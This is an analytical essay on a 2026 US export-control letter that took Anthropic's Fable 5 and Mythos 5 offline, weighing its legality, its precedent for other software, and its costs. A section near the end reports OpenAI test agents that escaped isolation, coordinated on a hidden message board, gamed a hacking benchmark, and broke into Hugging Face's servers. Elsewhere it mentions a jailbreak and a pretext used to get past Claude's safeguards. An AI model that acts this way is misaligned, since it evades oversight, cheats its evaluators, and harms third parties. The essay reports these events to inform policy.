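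The controlled cyberattack tools in Rozenshtein's argument about model outputs most likely fall under these entries. The entries probably don't cover a general-purpose model like Fable 5 itself, because nobody "specially designed" it to run intrusion software. If Commerce had applied the same terms to it anyway, a Canadian hospital or a German software company could have kept its access. So could most foreign engineers inside the United States, because the limit on private buyers does not apply to deemed exports. Even for software made for breaking into computers, BIS had chosen a much narrower restriction than the one it put on Anthropic.

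That process took more than eight years, though. An official who thinks a dangerous model has just gone online can't wait for two rounds of comments and a diplomatic conference. This is a serious objection to copying the process, but BIS also has a much faster way to publish a control.

### Software for reading satellite images

On January 6, 2020, BIS published a control on one narrow kind of AI software, and it took effect the same day. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), a program needed a license only if its makers had specially designed it to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI suited to images, to analyze geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of points that map a surface). It also had to do all of the following:

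1. Let a user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, in the imagery through a graphical interface.
2. Adjust the marked examples to a common scale, color and rotation.
3. Train the network on those examples and on others without the object.
4. Use the trained network to find more such objects by matching their rotational pattern.

An intelligence analyst could use a program like this to mark a few missile launchers and then search a whole province for others. The rule covered only programs that had all of the features. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* (2020), from the optics and photonics trade group SPIE, still advised companies making similar software for self-driving cars to read the rule carefully.

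BIS used a temporary category it had created in 2012 for items it wanted to control that had no permanent entry yet. Commerce needed the Defense and State departments to agree. The control would lapse after a year unless BIS renewed it or moved the software to a permanent entry, and the government had to propose a matching control to its allies. BIS reviewed license applications case by case. Exports to Canada were exempt, and the only other exception was for the US government's own use.

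BIS took comments for 60 days, although the statute excused it from doing so. It later extended the control to January 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). Little public evidence shows how the control affected sales or whether it kept the software from any foreign military.

The process matters more here than the software. BIS's form for this category lets it describe an item by model number, so Commerce could apparently have published a control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name, with immediate effect and an expiry date. Commerce would have needed agreement from Defense and State, which Kessler said it did not need for a letter. A public notice might also have drawn hackers' attention to an unfixed flaw. That would have justified secrecy if the order had stayed secret, but Axios reported it on the first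 evening. Publishing the control would not have solved Commerce's other problem, that chatting with a hosted model is probably not an export.

### Weights of the largest closed models

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was the first American export control on model weights. BIS announced it on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule was meant to keep advanced models from malicious actors while still allowing trusted foreign customers to get them, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule as the product of a broad interagency process.

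The control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. That many operations would take almost four months on ten thousand chips that each do a thousand trillion a second. A company needed a license to send such weights abroad, unless it was from the United States or one of 18 close allies and met certain conditions. BIS exempted open weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one, apparently because it had learned from PGP that a license requirement does little once everybody has a copy.

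The number made the rule easy to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it has used. But the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to how well a model can hack, and no guide to whether its safeguards work, which was the issue in June 2026. A fixed number also becomes outdated. The encryption limit rose from 40 bits to 56 and was then removed, all in under a decade, and the computing used to train a typical frontier model has grown quickly too.

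On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told its staff not to enforce it. Commerce left the rule in the regulations, though the announcement is often called the rescission. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told an advisory committee that June, "It's really scary to me. Either fix it or don't", and said she would advise clients to follow the published text, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

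The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, confirmed a year later that the rule was still legally in effect (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The entry for model weights was still on the control list on June 12, 2026, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as already gone. Lutnick's department refused to enforce this published control, and he used a private letter instead. The published control would not have stopped foreigners from using a hosted model, because it covered only copies of the weights.

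### The June letter beside the four

| Control | Published text | Public comment | Technical threshold | Exceptions | Who had to comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption (Commerce rules, 1996 and 2000) | Yes | Yes, after the rules took effect | Key length, mostly dropped in 2000 | Few at first, many from 2000 | Every exporter |
| Intrusion software (2021) | Yes | On the 2015 proposal and the 2021 rule | What the tool's makers designed it to do | Most countries and users | Every exporter |
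| Geospatial software (2020) | Yes | 60 days, after the rule took effect | Four technical features, all required | US government use; Canada exempt | Every exporter |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Yes | Four months, starting after the rule took effect | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Open weights exempt; companies from the US and 18 allies | Every exporter, though Commerce never enforced it |
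| Letter to Anthropic (2026) | No, until Bloomberg published it | None | None | None at first | Anthropic |

The comparison is a little unfair to Commerce, because BIS has long used private letters as well as published rules to control chips. But those letters mostly restricted sales to China and a few other countries, not to the whole world, and a public rule often followed. No public rule followed the June letter, and in November BIS deleted the only entry that covered model weights. The chip controls it published the same day set a numerical threshold for computing power and give data centers already serving affected customers 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster.

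The missing threshold is the hardest difference to defend. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who objected that the order was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Trump had ordered a classified benchmark only ten days earlier, and it was almost certainly unfinished. Officials told Amodei that the NSA had verified the jailbreak, according to a Politico report that Forecast International cites, but that shows only that the jailbreak worked. Without a threshold, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell how bad a jailbreak had to be before Commerce would act.

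Commerce can also avoid Congress by writing to one company. In May 2025, it announced in a press release that it would not enforce a rule. GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to both houses under the Congressional Review Act because it applied to the whole industry. The act exempts rules about a single named party, so Commerce probably didn't have to submit its letter to Anthropic, even though the letter took a model away from hundreds of millions of people.

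### Where the encryption comparison fails

People who doubt that Washington can control AI often point to encryption. The comparison works fairly well for open models. Nobody could recall the encryption program PGP after its release in 1991, and a developer likewise loses control of model weights once it publishes them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

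Anthropic recalled Fable 5 in under five hours. Its customers had no copies to keep using or pass on, so the order avoided the leaks that weakened the encryption rules from the start. Foreign models still limit what such an order can achieve, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. But even with foreign substitutes available, officials could have kept Fable 5 offline for as long as the order stood.

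The politics are different too. The encryption rules hurt every American software company, so the industry lobbied together for years. The June letter hurt only Anthropic, whose competitors stood to gain its customers. Some competitors may have worried about being next, but that is a weaker reason to fight than losing sales every month. Anthropic also lost its product all at once, which pushed it to settle quickly.

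The encryption rules also differed legally from the order to Anthropic because they covered copies of a program leaving the country. In 1996 Commerce counted posting encryption software online as an export unless the site took precautions. It listed sufficient ones: checking that the requesting computer's address was in the United States, showing a notice, and making the user acknowledge it. A website could follow that list and keep serving Americans. Anthropic got no such list, and an address check would not have been enough because its order depended on immigration status.

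BIS concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also said in several advisory opinions that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they can't download it and don't receive any code, license key or controlled technology. Fable 5's customers use the model in much this way, although its answers could arguably contain controlled technology. The encryption rules are therefore a weak precedent for the June order, even though they were far stricter than most software controls.

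Officials also have less reason to act without warning when a model is hosted, because it can be switched off after release. If they want to stop someone from posting a program, they have to act before it is online. With a hosted model, they can wait a weekend and still stop all later use, although they can't get back any attack code that a user obtained in that time.

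## Could the same method be used against any software company?

Commerce could send a letter like the one Anthropic received to almost any American software company, because very little in it depended on AI. The letter's legality, and the harm it would do before a judge could rule, would depend heavily on the product. As of early December 2026, no later "is informed" letter or similar order to a software or AI company is publicly known. Such letters are private, so one could exist, but a letter that took a popular product offline would be hard to hide.

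### How one order becomes a precedent

A binding precedent is a court ruling that lower courts have to follow. The June order produced no ruling, because Commerce withdrew it before any judge considered it. Courts also give some weight to what presidents have long done with Congress's knowledge, an idea usually traced to Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in the steel seizure case of 1952. But Frankfurter meant a practice that was systematic, unbroken and never questioned. The June order lasted 18 days, and members of Congress questioned it within a week.

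The order is still a precedent in a looser sense, because officials learned that it works. Anthropic took its models down within hours and later changed its safeguards. Axios reported that after the letter a senior official said of Lutnick, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem", and that Lutnick had previously been out of favor.

In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, agreed in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited the June order and the old limits on encryption as examples (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, and handles its relations with the companies. The task force had just told them to report incidents and warned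 that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Commerce's lawyers can also reuse the letter by changing the names. In June they had already found two legal provisions and worked out how to name a hosted product in a license requirement. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes Lutnick's withdrawal letter of June 30, in which he reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic therefore risks a new license requirement if it breaks its commitments, and Lutnick set no criteria for deciding whether it has.

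Companies have begun to prepare for another order. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they may need controls on every internal tool and automated agent that calls a restricted model, including future models. Spencer Fane suggests that customers make AI vendors promise in their contracts that they have no pending "is informed" letter. If Anthropic builds a way to check nationality, the next order would be easier to obey and would burden Americans less, which might make officials more willing to issue it.

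Joseph Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist on AI policy, thinks isolated actions like this can add up to a rule that nobody debated. He writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that this often happens with new technology because events move faster than rulemaking.

### Reasons to expect no repetition

Hoefer also told Axios that the order "could turn out to be a one-off" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A good deal supports this view. Commerce withdrew the order after less than three weeks, and it caused trouble for a program President Trump had created in July 2025 to sell packages of American chips, software and models to allies. Applications to the program were due on June 30, which happened to be the day Lutnick lifted the last controls. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the administration, told Axios that the order showed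 officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the program.

Officials have since used other methods as well. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that they obtained a joint commitment from six AI companies in September, when Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them. In November, BIS published a rule restricting remote access to chips. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but doubted that more regulation means more national security, S&P Global reported.

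There is no sign that Commerce sent OpenAI a letter after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company, in July. This is the best evidence that the June action was a one-off. The break-in was more serious than the Fable 5 jailbreak, which harmed nobody as far as is publicly known. An export control would have been an odd response, since the break-in came from a test and not from a foreign customer. But Lutnick acted in June even though the legal fit was poor then too.

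### Which parts of the method depend on AI?

The June order had six elements, and most of them would work on other software.

| Element | What happened in June | Would it work on other software? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A claimed security risk | Officials cited a jailbreak and possible use by foreign military intelligence | Yes; most widely used software has flaws, and foreign armies use plenty of it |
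| A named product | Lutnick named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes |
| A ban on all foreign persons | The order covered allies and Anthropic's own staff | Yes, though BIS's earlier letters mostly concerned China |
| A private letter | Only Anthropic received it | Yes; BIS had long used such letters for chips |
| A short deadline | The order took effect at once | Mainly if the product is hosted, so that the maker can switch it off |
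| A maker that can't sort users by nationality | Anthropic cut off Americans too | Yes for most consumer services, less so for business software |

The deadline and the sorting problem depend on how a company delivers its product. If a program runs on customers' own computers, its maker can stop new downloads, but the installed copies usually keep working. The companies most like Anthropic sell a hosted service to the general public and ask for little more than an email address and a credit card. There are a great many such companies, and few of them work mainly on AI.

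The security risk is the element most specific to AI. If researchers find a flaw in an accounting program, its maker can usually fix that flaw and demonstrate the fix. A general-purpose model has abilities its developer didn't plan, and Anthropic thinks nobody can currently make one impossible to jailbreak. Officials can therefore find a new reason to restrict a model at almost any time, which would be harder to do with an accounting program.

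How far the method could spread also depends on what officials count as a risk. Hoefer describes two tests. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do much more than it could with products already available to it. Under a capability-based test, officials ask only whether the model has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defense in June relied on the first test, since other models could do what Fable 5 had done.

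Hoefer was writing about AI models, but the choice between an incremental-risk test and a capability-based test matters even more for ordinary software. Most commercial programs have a foreign or free substitute, so few would fail the incremental-risk test. A capability-based test could catch any tool that recovers passwords or maps a network. Hoefer expects agencies to drift toward the capability-based test because it is easier to apply, since officials don't have to know what every competing product can do. His best argument for it is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. That argument is weaker for a hosted product, which the maker can still switch off.

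### A cloud vulnerability scanner

A vulnerability scanner checks a company's computers for known security flaws. If an American firm ran one on its own servers and a German bank logged in to read the results, the case would be similar to asking Fable 5 to find bugs. Commerce would have the same trouble showing an export, because the bank would use the scanner but never receive it. The report the bank got would be mostly about its own systems, and the rules on hacking tools exclude technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability.

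Commerce would have a better case if the scanner also worked through small programs that the customer installs on each machine. Sending one of those programs to Frankfurt is an export, so a letter could cover it. The bank might then lose much of the service even if a court later decided that logging in was lawful.

The scanner's maker could sort its customers much better than Anthropic could. It sells to organizations under contract, and an American customer could certify which of its staff are foreign. But that would take days or weeks, and a letter that took effect at once might still force the maker to suspend all its customers in the meantime.

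Officials might not need a valid letter to make a security company withdraw a feature. A phone call could be enough, because the company depends on its customers' trust and would lose some customers as soon as the government called its product a national security risk. It may also sell to federal agencies and not want to lose their business.

There is some reason to doubt that officials would try. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that imitates an attacker so that companies can test their defenses. Criminals have used pirated copies of it for years, and its American owner still sells it.

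### An encrypted messaging app

Commerce could show an export more easily with a messaging app than with Fable 5, because a person in Toronto who installs the app receives a copy of it. But the rest of the legal theory is weaker. Some makers, including Signal, publish their source code, and BIS's encryption rules generally put both that code and the corresponding compiled app outside the EAR. Giving a foreigner the compiled app inside the United States is not a deemed export, and carrying a message between two users is a service rather than a transfer of software.

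The section on emerging technology would be an especially bad basis for the order because it is subject to IEEPA's exemptions, one of which protects personal communication that doesn't transfer anything of value. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use IEEPA to remove the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat from American app stores, but judges blocked both bans before they took effect. The judge in the TikTok case relied partly on the exemptions, and the judge in the WeChat case on users' freedom of speech.

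A messaging company would still be in a worse practical position than the scanner's maker. It may know nothing about a user except a phone number, and an American number doesn't show that its owner is American. To obey an order like the one in June, the company would have to shut down for everybody.

Officials would probably pressure the app stores instead. Apple removed ICEBlock after the attorney general demanded it, without any export order. This is the best evidence that the government will press companies over ordinary software, but officials used a different kind of threat, and Apple had much less to lose from the removal than the app's developer did.

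### Hosted chip-design software

BIS had used "is informed" letters to restrict software before its June letter to Anthropic. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, that they needed licenses to sell it to customers in China. It lifted the requirement in early July as Washington and Beijing carried out a trade deal. But those letters covered only sales to China, so the companies could obey them and keep serving customers everywhere else.

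Some chip-design software is also on the control list, so its makers already check their customers. They have far fewer customers than a chatbot company does, and most are companies with long contracts. If Commerce barred all foreign persons from using the software, a supplier could probably keep most of its American business.

A hosted version would test the theory. Suppose an engineer in Munich lays out a chip on a server in Texas and then downloads the finished design. Under BIS's earlier advice on cloud software, her work on the server is not an export. But the chip layout she downloads is information for making a product, so it fits the EAR's definition of technology much better than a translated email does. If the chip is advanced enough, the download might need a license. The supplier could argue that she created most of the design herself, but some of the information in it could still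 come from the supplier or the factory that will make the chip.

The legal theory is therefore stronger here than it was for Fable 5, at least for some downloads. A worldwide ban would still be hard to defend, and it would hurt American chip companies that employ engineers in India or Israel. Those companies have a lot of influence in Washington, which would probably protect against a ban better than a lawsuit would.

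### An open-weight model that is already abroad

The method fails almost completely against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded in Paris and Shanghai. Because of the exception for published software, a letter can't restrict the model, and the developer couldn't recall the copies anyway.

Commerce has one possible argument, which is that a model with strict license terms was never really published. Some "open" models do limit who may use or redistribute them, so a court might agree. Such a ruling would not remove the copies already in Shanghai.

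If Commerce sent the letter the day before the developer posted the weights, its export argument would be strong, because the posting would send complete copies abroad. The main obstacle would then be the First Amendment. Officials who worry about an open model therefore have a reason to act before it is released. They can also tell a developer that they were unhappy with its last model and would like to see the next one before its release.

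### Who has warned of a wider precedent?

Most of the warnings are about other AI companies. Bloomberg reported, in a story reprinted by Insurance Journal, that the order could set a precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta. A bipartisan group of House members asked whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same treatment (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). The libertarian Cato Institute argued that if the administration thinks such restrictions are lawful and necessary, it should also restrict many other models with similar hacking abilities, because the law ought to treat like cases alike.

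Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said the industry wants to avoid one-off licensing for "any model or piece of software", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which relayed Politico. In March, his group, CCIA and two others had sent the White House a letter about the Pentagon's supply-chain label, warning that designating "any one American company" would have unintended consequences (CCIA, 2026). Lekas was asking Washington for a formal process, which is unusual for an industry whose trade groups are paid to resist regulation.

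Several law firms have also said the order matters beyond AI. Spencer Fane calls it unprecedented and a "precedent for software", though a co-writer of its article had represented Legion LegalTech in its suit against the order. Mayer Brown, which has no obvious stake of that kind, wrote that controlling access to a model creates uncertainty for cloud computing as well as for AI. Chamberlain Hrdlicka considers it a significant expansion to apply export law to software accessed through an API.

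Former officials have mostly criticized the lack of a standard. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The policy analyst Alasdair Phillips-Robins told Gizmodo that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". His objection is the most relevant to ordinary software, because nearly every product can be used unsafely.

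The administration says the order was about Anthropic's behavior. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business. Another told Politico that officials had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and turned to export controls only as "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On this account, a company that cooperates wouldn't face the same treatment. But software makers don't know what counts as cooperation. Anthropic had given the government early access to Fable 5, and officials still said that it hadn't worked with them.

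The export attorney Dilyn Loveless gives a different reason for calm in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The case for the order, according to Loveless, is that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. Hoefer agrees that controlling software was nothing new. But BIS's earlier controls mostly covered copies of software that changed hands. The June order worries other companies because it covered people who only used a service.

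### The slippery-slope argument

People who fear that the method will spread to all software rely on roughly these premises:

1. The June order worked, since it took two models offline within hours and won concessions from their developer.
2. No court or statute clearly prevents Commerce from doing it again.
3. Most of the method would work just as well on software that has nothing to do with AI.
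4. Officials will want to use it on such software, and will think the benefit is worth the cost.
5. The companies will give in before a judge can rule.

The first premise is true if success means getting Anthropic to act. The second is mostly true. The order was probably unlawful as applied to hosted access, but a challenger would have to meet a very strict standard to prove it. The third is true of consumer services and less true of business software, whose makers can often tell who their customers are.

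The fifth is plausible for a company that faces losing its product overnight. HSF Kramer suggests that Anthropic's success in negotiating could be a lesson for other businesses, but a company that negotiates will never obtain the court ruling that might protect the next company. A large supplier that loses only part of its foreign sales could afford to fight for longer.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Michael's threat in October was about AI companies, and no official is known to have threatened an ordinary software maker with a ban on all its foreign users. If AI developers have received no more letters, it may only be because they are obeying requests. That explanation doesn't apply to the rest of the software industry, which isn't part of the government's review of new models and has no comparable requests to obey. Nearly six months is a short time, though, and a future administration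 may see other risks. The chip-design letters also show that BIS will restrict ordinary software when it has a reason to, such as a dispute with China.

On this evidence, a second order against an AI developer is quite possible, but a worldwide ban on foreign users of an unrelated program is unlikely in the near future. An order can still harm software companies it isn't addressed to, because many programs now send their customers' requests to a hosted model and stop working properly when that model goes offline. Legion LegalTech, for example, received no letter from Commerce but lost a model it depended on.

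## What did stopping the models achieve, and what did it cost?

The government gained a better filter against one jailbreak and more access to Anthropic's future models. Nothing public shows that the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 prevented an attack, although a prevented attack may leave no evidence. The shutdown also did harm, most of it hard to quantify, but some changes people blamed on the order had other causes.

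### The case for acting fast

The security case for letting officials stop a model by letter is that some models can do serious harm, that officials may know about threats the developer can't see, that nobody can take back a capability once it has been released, and that Congress is too slow to help.

In November 2025, five months before it unveiled Mythos, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). A foreign state had therefore probably already abused a weaker model, and it was reasonable for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to worry about a stronger one.

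But those hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company that was testing defenses with permission. People who lie about their employer will probably lie about their nationality too. A ban on foreign users therefore mainly stops foreigners who are honest about their nationality, unless the developer checks documents well enough to catch spies.

Officials may also know things a developer doesn't. The NSA might learn that a customer is a front for a foreign military without being able to tell Anthropic how it knows. In June, however, the main known evidence was a report that Amazon had also given to Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that night that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Officials may also have had secret evidence that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says they didn't raise it in the talks, so the company couldn't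 have used it to close an account.

A developer can recall a hosted model, but it is harder to stop other developers from catching up. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be able to hack about as well as OpenAI's own. At best, then, restricting one model delays the spread of these abilities. The delay helps if defenders use it to repair their systems, but for the first two weeks the order also took Anthropic's best bug-finding model away from them.

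The argument that Congress is too slow is the easiest to accept. The House passed its remote access bill in January, and it is still not law. In July, OpenAI's agents took about two days to get from some exposed passwords to administrator-level control of another company's servers. Somebody has to be able to act faster than a legislature, but the need for speed doesn't justify giving so few reasons for an order or leaving it without an end date.

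### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious AI security incident of that summer began while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than in its public products to find out what the models could do. The model mainly responsible for the incident was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

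Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet. The agents found they could leave messages for one another there and make the service send internet requests for them. OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage in early July, which happened to wipe the messages, but by July 8 the agents had set up a new message board.

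On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Agents then used previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers, and by July 12 they had high-level access to several groups of machines. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among them.

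OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six-day inquiry at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

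A ban on foreign users would not have prevented any of this, because the research model had no customers. The Commerce Department could perhaps have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from handling it, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone's nationality mattered.

Delaying a launch wouldn't have helped either. Officials held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days and cleared it for general release on July 7. At that time, the agents rebuilding their message board were running on a model that nobody had asked to release. GPT-5.6 agents played a smaller part in the break-in, when they reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They were running with reduced safeguards, so a review of the version meant for customers could easily have missed the danger.

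The break-in also shows that the useful information was inside OpenAI. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The people who handled the outage in July did not understand how serious this was. To act earlier, officials would have needed either OpenAI to recognize the problem and tell them, or their own people inside the company.

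The incident supports the claim that advanced models can be dangerous. It is a good argument for some outside oversight of developers' internal tests, but not for export controls. OpenAI's response included isolating its test systems more strongly, using more computing power to monitor what its agents were thinking and doing, quarantining the research model, and delaying some training.

### What the government gained

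The clearest gain from the June order is Anthropic's new classifier, although the government's testers have published no results on it. The classifier probably made little difference to security, because other models could still do what it blocks in Fable 5.

Some of Anthropic's other promises may be more useful, because they concern jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Anthropic opened a program for outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks, and said it would have a team watching for urgent reports at all hours. It also agreed to give officials its reports on hackers' activities before publishing them. The company might have done some of this anyway, since in the month before launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

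A hacker who lost access to Fable 5 in June could still use other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed online throughout. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Cody reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and that Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview had succeeded more often.

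Cody concludes that the order did little for national security. That is probably right about Fable 5, whose users could reach its hacking abilities only by getting past its safeguards. It is less clear for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, although only a small group of selected organizations had it.

Chinese models may also have been good enough to replace the American ones. Two security evaluations found that they had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, unless the evaluators compared only models they could easily get. But if the evaluations are even roughly right, a Chinese intelligence service that lost access to Claude had a decent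 Chinese substitute.

### Who lost access

Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other older models remained available, so Claude users lost only the new models' advantages over them. This mattered most to people doing difficult security work or building products on Fable 5.

| Who lost access | Model | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public and ordinary business customers | Fable 5 | About 18 days |
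| US organizations on Commerce's approved list | Mythos 5 | Two weeks |
| Other Mythos 5 partners, including some abroad | Mythos 5 | More than 18 days for some |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both | Two weeks for Mythos 5, up to 18 days for Fable 5 |
| OpenAI customers outside the first 20 or so companies | GPT-5.6 | 13 days |

Before the shutdown, the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had used these models to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Cody. There is no public count of how many flaws went unfixed because of the order, but given that pace and a two-week interruption, the number could be large.

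Some of the harm also outlasted the order. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests, which CyberScoop expects will make Fable 5 even harder to use for defense. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that it is still unclear what will happen when somebody finds the next jailbreak. If Anthropic responds to each one by blocking more, defenders will continue to have harmless requests refused.

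Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a similar lesson from the break-in at his company, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Delangue has a commercial interest in openness because he runs a platform for sharing models, but his company had also just been attacked.

### Sales and financing

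The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed earlier that month to go public. A recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the ban lowered the chance of Anthropic going public before late May 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent. It thought the main problem was that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice.

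Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar orders could follow and could cause "significant reputational harm", according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Business Standard. It also listed "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety as a risk, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Companies list almost every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are evidence of a risk, not of lost sales. Anthropic went ahead with its plan to go public, and the full filing was released in October.

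There is no public figure for the revenue Anthropic lost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's sales reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second. That growth was slow by Anthropic's standards, but the order is an unlikely cause because the shutdown fell entirely in the second quarter. Mowshowitz suggests other reasons, including strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, customers' dislike of several Claude models, and Anthropic's rule that it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic had adopted that rule before the order, to help it investigate jailbreaks.

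The Pentagon said in mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The move resulted from the February dispute over military uses of Claude, not from the export order.

Other investors worried about the whole industry. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government control over launches was "hugely bearish", because investors may pay less for a company that can't decide when to sell its best product. This prediction is sensible, but there is no good estimate of how much value any AI company lost this way.

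### The program to export American AI

The order also worked against the American AI exports program, President Trump's effort to sell packages of American technology to allies. Companies in the program get faster export license reviews, priority for federal credit, and help from American officials dealing with foreign governments, according to Axios. Yet Trump's Commerce Department cut off every foreign user of one of the best American models, including users in the countries the program was meant to attract.

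A foreign hospital or ministry that buys such a package wants to know that it will still work next year. One tech industry source told Axios that customers would be slower to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. Other sources pointed out that the parts of a package depend on one another, so a restriction on one company's model can prevent the firms supplying the chips and software from making a sale. The White House replied that it was trying to balance innovation with national security.

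These two policies conflict, but it isn't clear how much damage the conflict did, because there are no public figures for applicants who withdrew or buyers who canceled.

### The split among the president's allies

David Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic. But after the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, he publicly backed the strategy of winning the AI race by favoring innovation and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios.

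The two positions are compatible if Anthropic was a special case because it had refused to fix a dangerous flaw. But OpenAI hadn't refused anything, and officials still asked it to wait. By then Sacks seems to have worried that an exception was becoming a policy. His opponents still in the administration, chiefly Lutnick and the two White House offices that had made the request to OpenAI, put more weight on how a model might be misused.

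Executives and investors were also divided, but not simply over whether to regulate. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, thought it important for the government to be involved. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear rules but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Both could accept a review of new models, but Pincus objected to not knowing what the review required.

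Sacks's main worry was that American developers would have to wait while Chinese ones did not. This would hurt the United States only if customers switched to Chinese models, and people abroad have said they might.

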